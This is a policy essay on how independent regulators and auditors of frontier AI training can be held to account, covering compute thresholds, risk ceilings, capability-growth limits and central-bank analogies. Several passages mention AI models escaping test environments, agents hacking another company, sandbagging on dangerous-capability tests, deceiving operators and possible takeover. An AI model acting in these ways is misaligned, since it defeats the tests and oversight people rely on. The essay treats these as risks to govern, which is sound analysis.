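# Accountability and transparency of independent bodies that license or audit frontier AI training

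## The bodies that license or audit frontier AI, and what it means to hold them to account

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the training that produces them. Only about five companies train such models, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Until recently, these developers alone decided what to train, how to test it and when to sell it. Governments, legislators and some of the developers now want outsiders to examine those decisions, and several proposals would let an outsider block them.

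Some of these bodies are regulators, which are public bodies with legal power over developers. Others are auditors, who check a developer's claims or compliance and report a conclusion but cannot grant or refuse permission. The European Union already has a regulator for general-purpose models. In the United States, Congress had not yet passed a federal AI law in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. In December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still found no clear consensus on what a final law would contain. Meanwhile, state laws, a federal testing centre and the companies' own promises partly fill the gap.

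Any of these bodies could do its work badly. A regulator might approve a dangerous model because its officials hope for jobs in the industry, or block a harmless one because a minister dislikes the company. An auditor might soften a finding to keep a client. Holding such a body to account means giving someone else the ability to discover such failures and act on them.

### From training run to release

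Developers begin building a frontier model with pre-training. They assemble a very large collection of text, computer code and often images, and software splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model is a network of adjustable numbers called weights. For any passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable next time. It repeats this over trillions of tokens to reduce −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. This quantity is close to zero when the model is confident and correct, and very large when it is confident and wrong. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that this simple exercise produces surprisingly broad abilities, and that dangerous ones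 can arise without warning. It therefore defines frontier models by what they *could* do, because many safeguards have to apply before anyone knows whether a dangerous ability exists.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as answering a question, repairing a program or operating a computer over many steps. A person, an automatic test or another model scores each attempt, and the training software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use this stage to make models follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The model is already taking actions during this stage, sometimes with real tools.

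A developer's staff can use a model to write code, run experiments or help build its successor well before any customer sees it. Outsiders learn of this internal use only if the developer tells them or a law compels disclosure. The developer can later release the model in two main ways. It can host the model and sell access through a chat service or a programming interface, which lets it keep the weights and switch the model off. Or it can publish the weights, after which no order can retrieve the copies others have made.

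An outside body could step in at any of these points, and the evidence available to it grows over time. Before pre-training, it can review only the developer's plans for data, computing power and building security. During training, the developer saves intermediate versions of the model, which an evaluator with access could examine. Before internal use or release, there is a working model to test. After release, there are also incident reports and records of how people used the model. Early intervention can prevent more harm but has to rely on forecasts.

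Late intervention can miss the harm altogether. In the summer of 2026 AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, as WLRN reported in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Representative Sara Jacobs, in a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), complained of models that "break out of test environments". A check at the moment of release does nothing about a model that causes damage while its developer is still testing it. The same gap drew criticism to a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, under which, as Biometric Update described it in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Energy Department would test the most powerful models before they reached the market. MIRI, in *The Hawley-Blumenthal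 AI Risk Evaluation Act*, objected that developers would have no duty to disclose anything before training or internal use. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival.)

### What each kind of body can compel

An evaluator tests a model and reports the results, such as how much the model helps an amateur attack a computer network. The main American evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) noted that CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers, and she doubted that review without consequences amounts to meaningful oversight. Making the tests compulsory would not by itself add consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework that would require every frontier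 model to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could not stop the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI had not finished by a deadline. The institute concluded that such a requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff and tools.

Auditing differs from evaluation in that the auditor compares what a developer does with what the developer promised or what the law requires, and states whether the two match. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses "audit" more loosely, to include evaluations, but usefully divides the work into developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it, three steps that different people can do. Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes, nearly all American. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors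 collect and judge the evidence on each device, and the public body judges only the auditors. Across the nine regimes, governments did more of the work themselves where possible harm to third parties was high, risks were uncertain, information was sensitive and checking was expensive. All four conditions hold for frontier AI, so Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the safety-critical tests. Their study did not measure whether the audits worked.

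Supervision and licensing add the power to give developers orders. A supervised developer may proceed without permission, but the authority can demand records, order changes and punish violations. Licensing requires the developer to get permission first. Anderljung and colleagues put forward both as ways to enforce safety requirements, with a licence for deployment and potentially for development. The Senate's MONITOR Act would require approval before each advanced model is released, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A licence can also apply to a company rather than a model. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed charters, modelled on those of national banks, that AI companies would have to renew every ten years (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

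The sharpest difference between supervision and licensing is that a developer can release a model if a supervisor does nothing, but must wait if a licensor does nothing. Understaffing therefore makes a supervisor a formality and a licensor a bottleneck. If the developer may proceed once a deadline passes, licensing becomes close to supervision. The word "licence" can also refer to the approval of assessors rather than developers. WLRN reported that the original FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would have a new Commerce official license the organisations that assess developers. Developers themselves would need no licence.

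### Actor, forum, consequences

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, follows scholars who trace the word "accountability" to bookkeeping in the decades after the Norman conquest of England, when William I required property holders to render a count of what they possessed. Now authorities answer to citizens instead. Bovens thought the word had become so appealing that it could mean almost anything, including efficiency, fairness and good manners. He proposed a narrow definition so that researchers could establish whether anyone holds an agency to account.

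He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, here a regulator or an auditor, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which may be a court, a parliament, a minister, an audit office or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. This definition excludes explanations that an agency gives only when it chooses, press releases addressed to nobody in particular, and hearings at which members may listen but not ask questions.

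Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences, and some hold that reporting, justification and debate are enough. Bovens sided with those who require the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is merely volunteering information. But he chose the milder word "consequences", since many ombudsmen have no formal power to punish and still secure redress. The body that asks the questions need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office exposes mismanagement, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses the agency. This matters for AI testing bodies because their overseers may be able to embarrass them long before anyone can overrule them.

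A body is transparent when outsiders can see its aims, evidence, procedures, decisions and reasons. Bovens treats transparency as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because publishing information does not ensure that any particular forum will examine it. If CAISI publishes its test results for a model, it is being transparent about them. It is also accountable for the tests if a congressional committee can then summon its director, ask why the tests left out a known danger, and cut its budget if the answer is poor. Consultation does not count as accountability either, because a regulator that invites comments on a draft policy is gathering opinions in advance, whereas accountability concerns past conduct.

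The US government has already used its power over frontier AI without many of these accountability mechanisms. In June 2026, CNA reported, it forced the developer Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, criticized officials for improvising with legal powers designed for other purposes and for giving the company no due process when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model. The institute left open whether the controls were wise. Even when a decision is right, there may be no established way to challenge it.

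### Rules, standards and discretion

A forum also needs a rule or a standard to judge against. A rule specifies what it requires before a case arises, while a standard leaves that to be judged in each case. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill uses a rule: it would cover every developer whose systems cross a set threshold of computing power, and anyone with the figures could check whether an official had applied it correctly. The original FRONTIER Act uses a standard. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", and two honest officials could apply that phrase differently to the same test results.

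Many provisions combine a fixed rule with judgment. According to CNA, citing a Politico report, Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than US$1 billion in damages, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The thresholds are numerical, but somebody must still judge whether harm on that scale is foreseeable and imminent, and most disputes would probably be about that judgment.

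Discretion is the freedom to choose among lawful decisions. An official who *may* block a model once it reaches a numerical threshold has discretion, while one who *must* block it at that threshold has none. A forum can quite easily find that an official has breached a rule, but when the official is applying a standard or has wide discretion, the forum depends much more on the reasons the official gives.

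### Independence, and its price

A body's independence depends on who can remove its members and who pays them. An official whom a minister can dismiss at will has to consider the minister's displeasure in every decision. Legislatures reduce this pressure by setting fixed terms and allowing dismissal only on stated grounds, such as misconduct. CAISI has no such legal protection. It lacks formal authorisation from Congress, as FedScoop reported in *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. A House draft of June 2026 would establish the centre in law and authorise $100 million a year for three years.

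Auditors can also depend on whoever funds them. Stein and colleagues distinguish auditors inside the developer, outside auditors whom the developer selects or pays, and auditors independent of it, such as public bodies and academics. They cite earlier research in which private auditors with conflicts of interest produced poor audits. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators provided the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators could not be paid more for a favorable result, but they would still want to be hired again. Public bodies depend on whoever approves their budgets and can cut them, and Jayapal's charter authority would depend on fees from the companies it charters. Political independence does not guarantee financial independence, since a private auditor may have nothing to fear from any minister but depend on one developer for most of its income.

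Legislators make a body independent so that it can resist pressure from developers and politicians, but a body free from all outside pressure is accountable to no one. Bovens's definition eases this conflict somewhat, because it treats accountability as something that happens after a decision. A committee can therefore hold a regulator to account by examining its past decisions, without controlling it as a minister who could dictate its future decisions would. But if the committee can end an official's career over a past decision, officials will anticipate its members' wishes when they make new ones.

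The three leading federal bills would all place the new regulator in the Commerce Department, where a recent case shows why accountability matters in practice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts a New York Times report on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of the chip maker Nvidia. Commerce agents had investigated the firm for months over suspected smuggling when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said that the department had followed proper procedure. He may be right, but the department's own assurance won't persuade anyone who already doubts it, so an outside forum matters even when officials have behaved well.

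### The bodies as of December 2026

The table lists the main bodies and proposals. Its last column names who can question each body, or question the officials responsible for it. Not everyone listed there can punish the body.

| Body or proposal | Legal basis | Power | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | EU AI Act of 2024; part of the European Commission | Demand information, evaluate models; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model and fine its developer | EU courts; European Parliament |
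| UK AI Security Institute | No statute of its own; part of a government department | Test models by agreement with developers | The department's minister; Parliament |
| CAISI (US) | Executive decision; no authorisation from Congress | Test models by voluntary agreement | Commerce Secretary; congressional committees |
| State frontier AI laws (California, New York, Illinois) | State statutes | In California, require safety documents and incident reports; the Attorney General seeks penalties | State courts and legislatures |
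| Embedded evaluators | Agreement with the developer | See internal models, records and staff as the agreement allows | No forum fixed by federal law |
| Federal bills (MONITOR, SAFE AI, FRONTIER) | None yet in force | Would require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models | Congress and federal courts, if enacted |

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer. Senator Adam Schiff, the sponsor of the MONITOR Act, called independent monitors of this kind one of the most promising suggestions, and argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that legislation must require them at every company. The table omits the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, because it creates no public body. Its signatories instead agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met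 with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, and a committee of each company's board is to review compliance.

Most of the powers now in force concern finished models, safety documents and release. California's law, which is typical, requires developers to publish how they follow good safety practice and to report severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, offers a reason for the pattern. In its comparison, which runs to June 2026, the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law.

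Few regulatory powers cover the decision to start a training run. The EU AI Act comes closest, requiring a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set threshold of training computation. This notice informs the Commission but does not let it veto the run. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest among the American proposals. Hashim and colleagues report that under the bill, CAISI could make developers follow limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

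## What such a body controls, and why the answer is unclear

If the SAFE AI Act lets CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow, CAISI will have a quantity to set, much as a central bank sets an interest rate. Central bankers are powerful and unelected, but outsiders can tell fairly easily whether they are meeting their goal. This depends on features of monetary policy that frontier AI may lack.

### How a central bank's failures become visible

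The UK government sets the Bank of England a target of 2 percent annual consumer price inflation. A committee at the Bank chooses the policy rate, which is the interest rate the Bank pays on commercial banks' deposits. When the committee raises this rate, commercial banks charge more for loans, households and firms spend less, and prices eventually rise more slowly. The Office for National Statistics, which the Bank does not run, publishes the inflation rate every month. If inflation is more than one percentage point away from the target, the Bank's governor must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why and describing the Bank's response.

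*How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994), by the economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer, distinguishes two kinds of independence. A central bank has goal independence if it sets its own aims, such as how much inflation to tolerate. It has instrument independence if it can choose how to reach its goal, for example by changing the interest rate without asking a minister. Debelle and Fischer favoured instrument independence without goal independence, so that elected politicians would choose the aim and officials who do not have to win elections would choose the means. This division fails when the goal is vague, because a bank told only to promote "economic welfare" would have to decide what that meant, and so would be choosing its own goal.

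British inflation reached 11.1 percent in October 2022, and anyone could see, without access to the Bank of England's internal papers, that it had missed its target. People could still disagree about how much of this was the Bank's fault, because war in Ukraine had raised energy prices. The failure itself was clear because the target was a number and an outside body measured inflation every month. The Bank also had decades of evidence that interest rates affect inflation.

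### Controlling what goes into development

Legislators, developers and researchers have suggested at least six things that an AI regulator could control. Several come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The table gives an example of each and uses "compute" to mean computing power.

| What the regulator controls | Example | What somebody must observe |
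|---|---|---|
| Training-compute threshold | 10^26 operations | Operations used to train a model |
| Minimum compute shares | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | What each part of a developer's compute is doing |
| Lag on models used for AI research | Nine months | Which models help with research, and their age |
| Bound on capability growth | No agreed figure | Test scores of released and internal models |
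| Ceiling on assessed risk | 1% a month per company | Assessors' estimates of catastrophic risk |
| Licence or blocking order | Yes or no | Whatever evidence the legal test requires |

A training-compute threshold is the easiest of these to check. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and uses 40 percent of that capacity. The chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second in total, so they reach 10^26 operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. An auditor can compare the developer's figures with the records of the data centre that ran the chips.

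The Hawley-Blumenthal bill uses this threshold only to decide which models the Energy Department must evaluate. According to Biometric Update, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it. The threshold is therefore more like a rule about which firms count as banks than like an interest rate. A regulator would have something closer to a policy instrument if it could set the largest training run allowed and change that limit over time.

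Even then, the connection with safety would be loose. A developer that finds a better training method can get the same dangerous ability from fewer operations. It can also combine several models, each below the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, similarly called individual models a poor target for regulation because powerful systems now join multiple models to other software and hardware.

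Measuring the cost of training instead creates different gaps. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would cover systems whose training used more than $100 million of compute at US cloud prices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). As cloud prices fall, $100 million buys more operations, so the threshold would loosen without anyone deciding to change it. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, so a new model would not be covered, however dangerous it was.

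A regulator could set, and later adjust, the minimum shares of compute that developers must devote to particular uses. The AI Futures Project suggests that developers spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Setting the customer share at 100 percent would amount to a pause, since any compute that customers did not use would have to sit idle.

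These shares would require a large change. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one developer's accounts, which show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. The regulator would also need to know what the compute was used for. Gan, an economist, notes that cloud providers can distinguish training a model from running one, but that separating safety research from research that improves capabilities is much harder. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as either.

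The AI Futures Project proposes to solve this by making developers publish their safety work. A company that secretly used compute reserved for safety to improve capabilities would pay for the work alone and then have to share the results with its competitors. Auditors would mostly check whether the company had published its work, and would not have to decide what the work was for. But if a company had to publish the code it used in safety experiments, it might avoid using its most advanced code, which would make the experiments less useful. The project would therefore let companies keep some things secret, such as code that reveals a model's design, and would start with a safety share of perhaps 5 percent while the regulator worked out the details.

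Developers could also disguise research as customer service. For example, a developer could sell model access to a friendly company, have that company generate training data, and buy the data back. The project would ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer records, and auditors inside the developer would check compliance. According to the project, interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

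The effect of all this on the speed of development is uncertain, and smaller than the percentages suggest. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. He assumes that this takes 18 months when developers devote half their compute to capability research, that total compute doubles every six months, and that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. If *x* is the percentage of compute that goes to capability research, the number of months *T* follows from:

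2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the period from 18 months to 22. Cutting it to 5 percent lengthens the period only to about 33 months, because the total keeps growing. These figures depend on assumptions that nobody has tested at such capability levels, but they suggest that a regulator would have to cut the share deeply to get much delay.

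Delay is also not the same as safety. In the same model, requiring every developer to put 25 percent of its compute into safety research reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, presents these probabilities as a scenario, not as estimates. They depend partly on how much protection a given amount of safety research provides, and Gan points out that nobody has measured this. A central bank that raises interest rates may misjudge how far inflation will fall, but it can learn from past episodes. An AI regulator that raised the safety share from 5 to 25 percent would have very little idea how much risk it had removed.

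The nine-month lag would more directly restrict AI systems that help build their successors. Developers could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow development most when models were improving fastest. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. Since a developer could sell a model before using it for research, the public would no longer get access months after the developer's staff.

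To enforce the lag, auditors would have to look at a model's activity and decide whether it was helping with AI research. That would be easy if the model were writing training code, but harder if an engineer asked a new model to explain a statistical method and then used the answer in an experiment. Exceptions for testing and safety work would create more ways around the rule, and the AI Futures Project would drop them if they proved too easy to exploit. A company that updates its models continually could also dispute when a given model "finished training".

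Versions of this idea have reached the legislative debate. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use powerful new models to build more advanced ones. A revised FRONTIER Act would instead require disclosure and audits of such work, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Officials would then have information about the practice but no waiting period to set.

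### Controlling the growth of capabilities

A bound on capability growth would regulate what developers achieve and let them choose the inputs. There is little evidence so far that the SAFE AI Act would include such a power. Hashim and colleagues reported that it would, but as of November 2026 the sponsors had released only an outline, and one of them, Don Beyer, said they were still seeking advice on the text. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs mentions safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, but not growth limits. Until there is a bill, nobody can say what unit CAISI would use, who would choose the limit, or what would happen to a developer that exceeded it by accident.

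Accidents are likely because developers do not know exactly how capable a model will be before they train it. A central bank can set its interest rate at precisely 4 percent, but a regulator that wants capabilities to grow by a certain amount can only restrict compute or research and then test the models to measure the result. Capability growth is therefore better understood as an intermediate target, between the regulator's instrument and its final goal.

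The AI Futures Project suggests measuring capability growth with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many tests, and adjusting the compute shares in response. If capabilities grew too fast, the regulator would raise the share reserved for customers. This comes closest to the central-bank arrangement, since the regulator has an instrument and an outside body can publish a regular measurement. But it measures only how fast capabilities grow, so a developer could stay within the limit and still build a model that deceives its operators.

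Britain's experience with monetary policy also suggests that the measurement could deteriorate. In the 1970s and 1980s, British governments tried to control inflation by targeting the growth of the money supply, which had previously moved with spending. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, warned that statistical relationships tend to collapse once officials use them for control. The relationship between money and spending did become unreliable, and the government abandoned its main target in the 1980s.

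An AI developer can spoil the measurement more directly than a bank could, by training a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which is known as sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks, which should bring back a hidden ability, and by using AI to search the developer's research records for signs of the deception. Secret test questions would also help. But even with these methods, a general index would still count harmless improvements, such as better translation, along with dangerous ones, such as better hacking.

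No American regulator has such an instrument. Gan observes that even the White House Accord provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

### Saying yes or no

A licensing or blocking power gives the regulator a yes-or-no choice rather than gradual control. CNA reported that under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend its development or use. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown as well as a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

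Such a power can be closely tied to safety if the evidence is good, because the regulator can consider each model and its safeguards. But developers will have reasons to shape that evidence. They can choose favourable tests, or present a large advance as a series of minor updates, none of which seems to need a new decision. If the regulator acts only before release, developers can avoid review by keeping the model inside the company, a gap that MIRI criticised in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

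The decisions are also hard to learn from. If a regulator approves ten models and none causes a disaster, it may have judged them well, or the models may have been harmless anyway. If it blocks one, no one finds out what would have happened. A wrongful refusal frustrates the developer and prevents people from receiving the model's benefits, but a wrongful approval can end in a visible catastrophe. Officials who expect blame only for wrongful approvals will tend to be too cautious. Extra caution may be desirable when the harm is irreversible, but no one can tell from the record of approvals and refusals whether officials have gone too far.

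### A ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project calls limits on compute and capability imperfect proxies for the actual goal of lowering risk. In its preferred system, the regulator would limit risk directly. Several outside assessors with employee-level access to a company would each estimate the probability that it causes an irreversible AI takeover during a coming period. The regulator would require the company to keep the weighted average of these estimates below a ceiling, such as 1 percent a month.

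A risk ceiling is attractive because a company could meet it in whatever way reduced risk most cheaply. If staff caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, withdrawing that model would immediately lower the assessed risk, whereas under a compute limit the company would get no credit for withdrawing it. Under a risk ceiling, the company would also gain from choosing a safer design that needed ten times as much compute, and could move faster when it had a strong safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe).

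Even if each company's risk of causing a catastrophe is limited to 1 percent a month, the total risk can become large. Three companies running exactly at that limit for 17 months accumulate 3 × 17 = 51 company-months of risk. If their risks are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^51, or about 40 percent. This matches the AI Futures Project's example, in which regulation reduces the risk from 75 to around 40 percent. The project acknowledges that this is enormously high and notes that American aviation rules allow no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour.

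The monthly ceiling does not limit the total risk, either. If development took 30 months, the total risk from the same three companies would be about 60 percent. If a fourth company joined them, the 17-month figure would rise to about 50 percent. These figures assume that the companies' failures are independent. If all three used the same flawed technique and would fail in the same month or not at all, the total over 17 months would be 16 percent. A legislature that wanted to limit total risk would have to cap the sum across companies and months, and decide how to divide that limit among them.

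It is very hard to see what observation would show that the regulator had missed its target. If the true risk were 3 percent a month per company, three times the ceiling, the chance of six months without a catastrophe would still be 58 percent, compared with 83 percent if the regulator were exactly on target. Six such months would therefore favour the regulator's claim of success by odds of only about 1.4 to 1. A catastrophe would not settle the matter either, since even a regulator that met its target would have a 40 percent chance of one within 17 months. If humans had irreversibly lost control, parliament might also no longer exist to hold an inquiry.

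A forum could get better evidence by testing the assessors on smaller and more frequent events. Suppose they gave each of three companies a 5 percent chance per month of a model escaping its test environment. That implies about two escapes a year. If the estimates were right and the risks were independent, there would be a less than 1 percent chance of escapes in six or more of the year's 36 company-months, so a result that bad would give the forum good reason to distrust the assessors. But someone who predicts escapes accurately may still be badly wrong about takeover, for which there are no past cases to learn from. The AI Futures Project favours setting ceilings for several levels of harm, and points out that an existing risk report by METR, a non-profit evaluator, contains no numerical risk estimates.

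This uncertainty makes the regulator easier to abuse, which gives compute rules a considerable advantage in accountability. A compute limit applies equally to every developer, so a government cannot use it to punish a company it dislikes. An official might take a bribe to ignore a violation, but the compute records could expose him. If a biased assessor puts a disfavoured company's risk at 1.2 percent instead of 0.8, it may be impossible to prove the judgment was dishonest. Companies, meanwhile, will press assessors for lower estimates. The project still considers a well-run risk ceiling the best option, but accepts that a poor one could crowd out rules that are harder to manipulate.

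Politicians may make the regulator's position worse by asking it to limit delay as well as risk. They worry that China will catch up if American companies slow down. The AI Futures Project estimates that catching up would take about a year if the United States halted. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines whether a regulator can promise both a risk ceiling and a delay of no more than 12 months. In his scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, so it can take up to 30 with the delay. Without further safety research, the final model would carry about 57 times the permitted risk. Safety research must halve that risk almost six times to get below the ceiling, which takes at least 17 months even if all compute goes to safety.

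That seems to leave time to spare. But if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the promised ceiling and the promised deadline, and the regulator must commit to its rules before it knows whether this is the case. A regulator that later exceeded either one could say that the task had been impossible. That might be true, and a congressional committee would find it hard to check.

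### Financial stability, a goal without a number

Central banks have another responsibility that resembles AI regulation much more closely than monetary policy does. After the 2008 financial crisis, Parliament gave the Bank of England a Financial Policy Committee, which received its statutory powers in 2013. Its main task is to make the financial system more resilient by identifying and reducing risks to the system as a whole. The law does not define resilience with a number, and no statistical office publishes a monthly figure for it.

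The committee can make banks fund themselves with more of their shareholders' money in good years, to absorb losses in bad ones. It can direct other regulators to limit mortgages that are large relative to the borrower's income. It can also make recommendations to those regulators, who must follow them or publicly explain why not. But the committee has no regular measurement that would show whether it had used these powers well.

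The committee compensates by explaining a great deal. It publishes a record of its policy meetings, a long report twice a year on the risks it sees, and statements on how it intends to use its main powers and which indicators it will watch. The Treasury sends it a letter every year with the government's priorities, and MPs question its members in public.

Stress tests are probably the most useful of the Bank of England's practices for an AI regulator to copy. The Bank describes an imaginary recession, including falls in output and house prices, and works out how much capital each large bank would have left. It publishes each bank's result by name. The Co-operative Bank failed the first of these tests in 2014. Publishing this detail gives outsiders a far better basis for questioning officials than a general assurance that the system is resilient. They can criticise the scenario as too mild,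 compare banks, and ask what the Bank did about the weak ones.

Stress tests cover only the dangers and institutions that somebody thought to include. In September 2022, a British government budget announcement caused government bond prices to fall sharply. Many pension funds had used borrowed money to increase their exposure to these bonds. They suddenly needed cash and sold bonds to get it, which pushed prices down further until the Bank of England bought bonds itself. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had identified this kind of borrowing as a risk in 2018, but it did not recommend until March 2023 that the funds be able to withstand a rise in bond yields of around 2.5 percentage points. Years of published reports and hearings had not made the weakness obvious to the people overseeing the committee. It was also unclear afterwards how much to blame the committee, because other regulators,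 some of them abroad, supervised the funds.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks legislatures should be much more careful about giving such tasks to officials they cannot direct. In *Unelected Power* (2018), he sets out principles for delegation. The legislature should be able to state a goal that outsiders can monitor, and society's preferences about that goal should be reasonably settled. There should be good reason to expect the agency's instruments to work, and enough experts outside it to debate its decisions. The agency should not have to make major choices about values or about who gains and who loses. The legislature must also be able to oversee the agency.

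An independent AI regulator would currently struggle to satisfy these principles. Preferences are unsettled. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, while Amodei considers even a pause undesirable. No one knows how much the proposed instruments would improve safety, and many of the people best able to judge are employed by the developers. Dividing up compute also has large distributional effects. Gan's paper on the allocation of compute is largely about whether safety research should take its compute from customers, who would lose services now, or from capability research, which would delay better services for everyone. A regulator that set the shares would be choosing between these groups of people.

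Tucker's objection applies most strongly to the level of the risk ceiling. The AI Futures Project derived its 1 percent example from what the United States might achieve while staying ahead of China, not from a view about how much risk the public should have to accept. If a law tells the regulator only to keep risk "acceptable", unelected officials will have to choose the number. The regulator would then have what Debelle and Fischer call goal independence, over a question much larger than the inflation rate.

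Tucker argues that elected politicians should decide how resilient the financial system must be and leave the agency to bring it to that level. Legislators could do something similar for AI by specifying what a developer's defences must withstand. The AI Kill Switch Act is a start, since it would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems. A regulator could order a drill, time how long the shutdown took, and report the result to Congress. The drill could expose a serious failure before a catastrophe did, though it would not show that the models were safe. The duty would also have to cover more than the bill does, because the bill applies only to systems that companies offer to others. As Broadband Breakfast noted, the Hugging Face breach began with a model that OpenAI had not released.

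## The criteria for passing or failing a developer

A regulator that times a shutdown drill must set the time limit beforehand. Otherwise it can call any result a pass, and a congressional committee has no standard to check the verdict against. Officials already make such decisions without published criteria. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents model releases on "unspecified criteria".

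The laws and proposals so far use five main kinds of criterion: the size of the model or the developer, what the model can do, whether the developer followed its own safety framework, whether it met the government's minimum standards, and whether a reviewer accepts its safety case. Criteria that are easier for outsiders to check are usually weaker evidence of safety.

### Size and capability

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which includes any model with high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. A developer can contest the classification with evidence about what its model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).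 The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but it must consider a list of factors, including the number of weights, the training data and the compute, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*. Outsiders can check a count of operations against the threshold, but a designation is much harder to check because the list has no formula for combining its factors.

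Several American proposals set the figure ten times higher and add a financial test. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover developers that train a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Anthropic's policy framework would cover companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Accountants can verify such figures, but a developer that trained an equally dangerous model for $90 million would escape ARI's rules.

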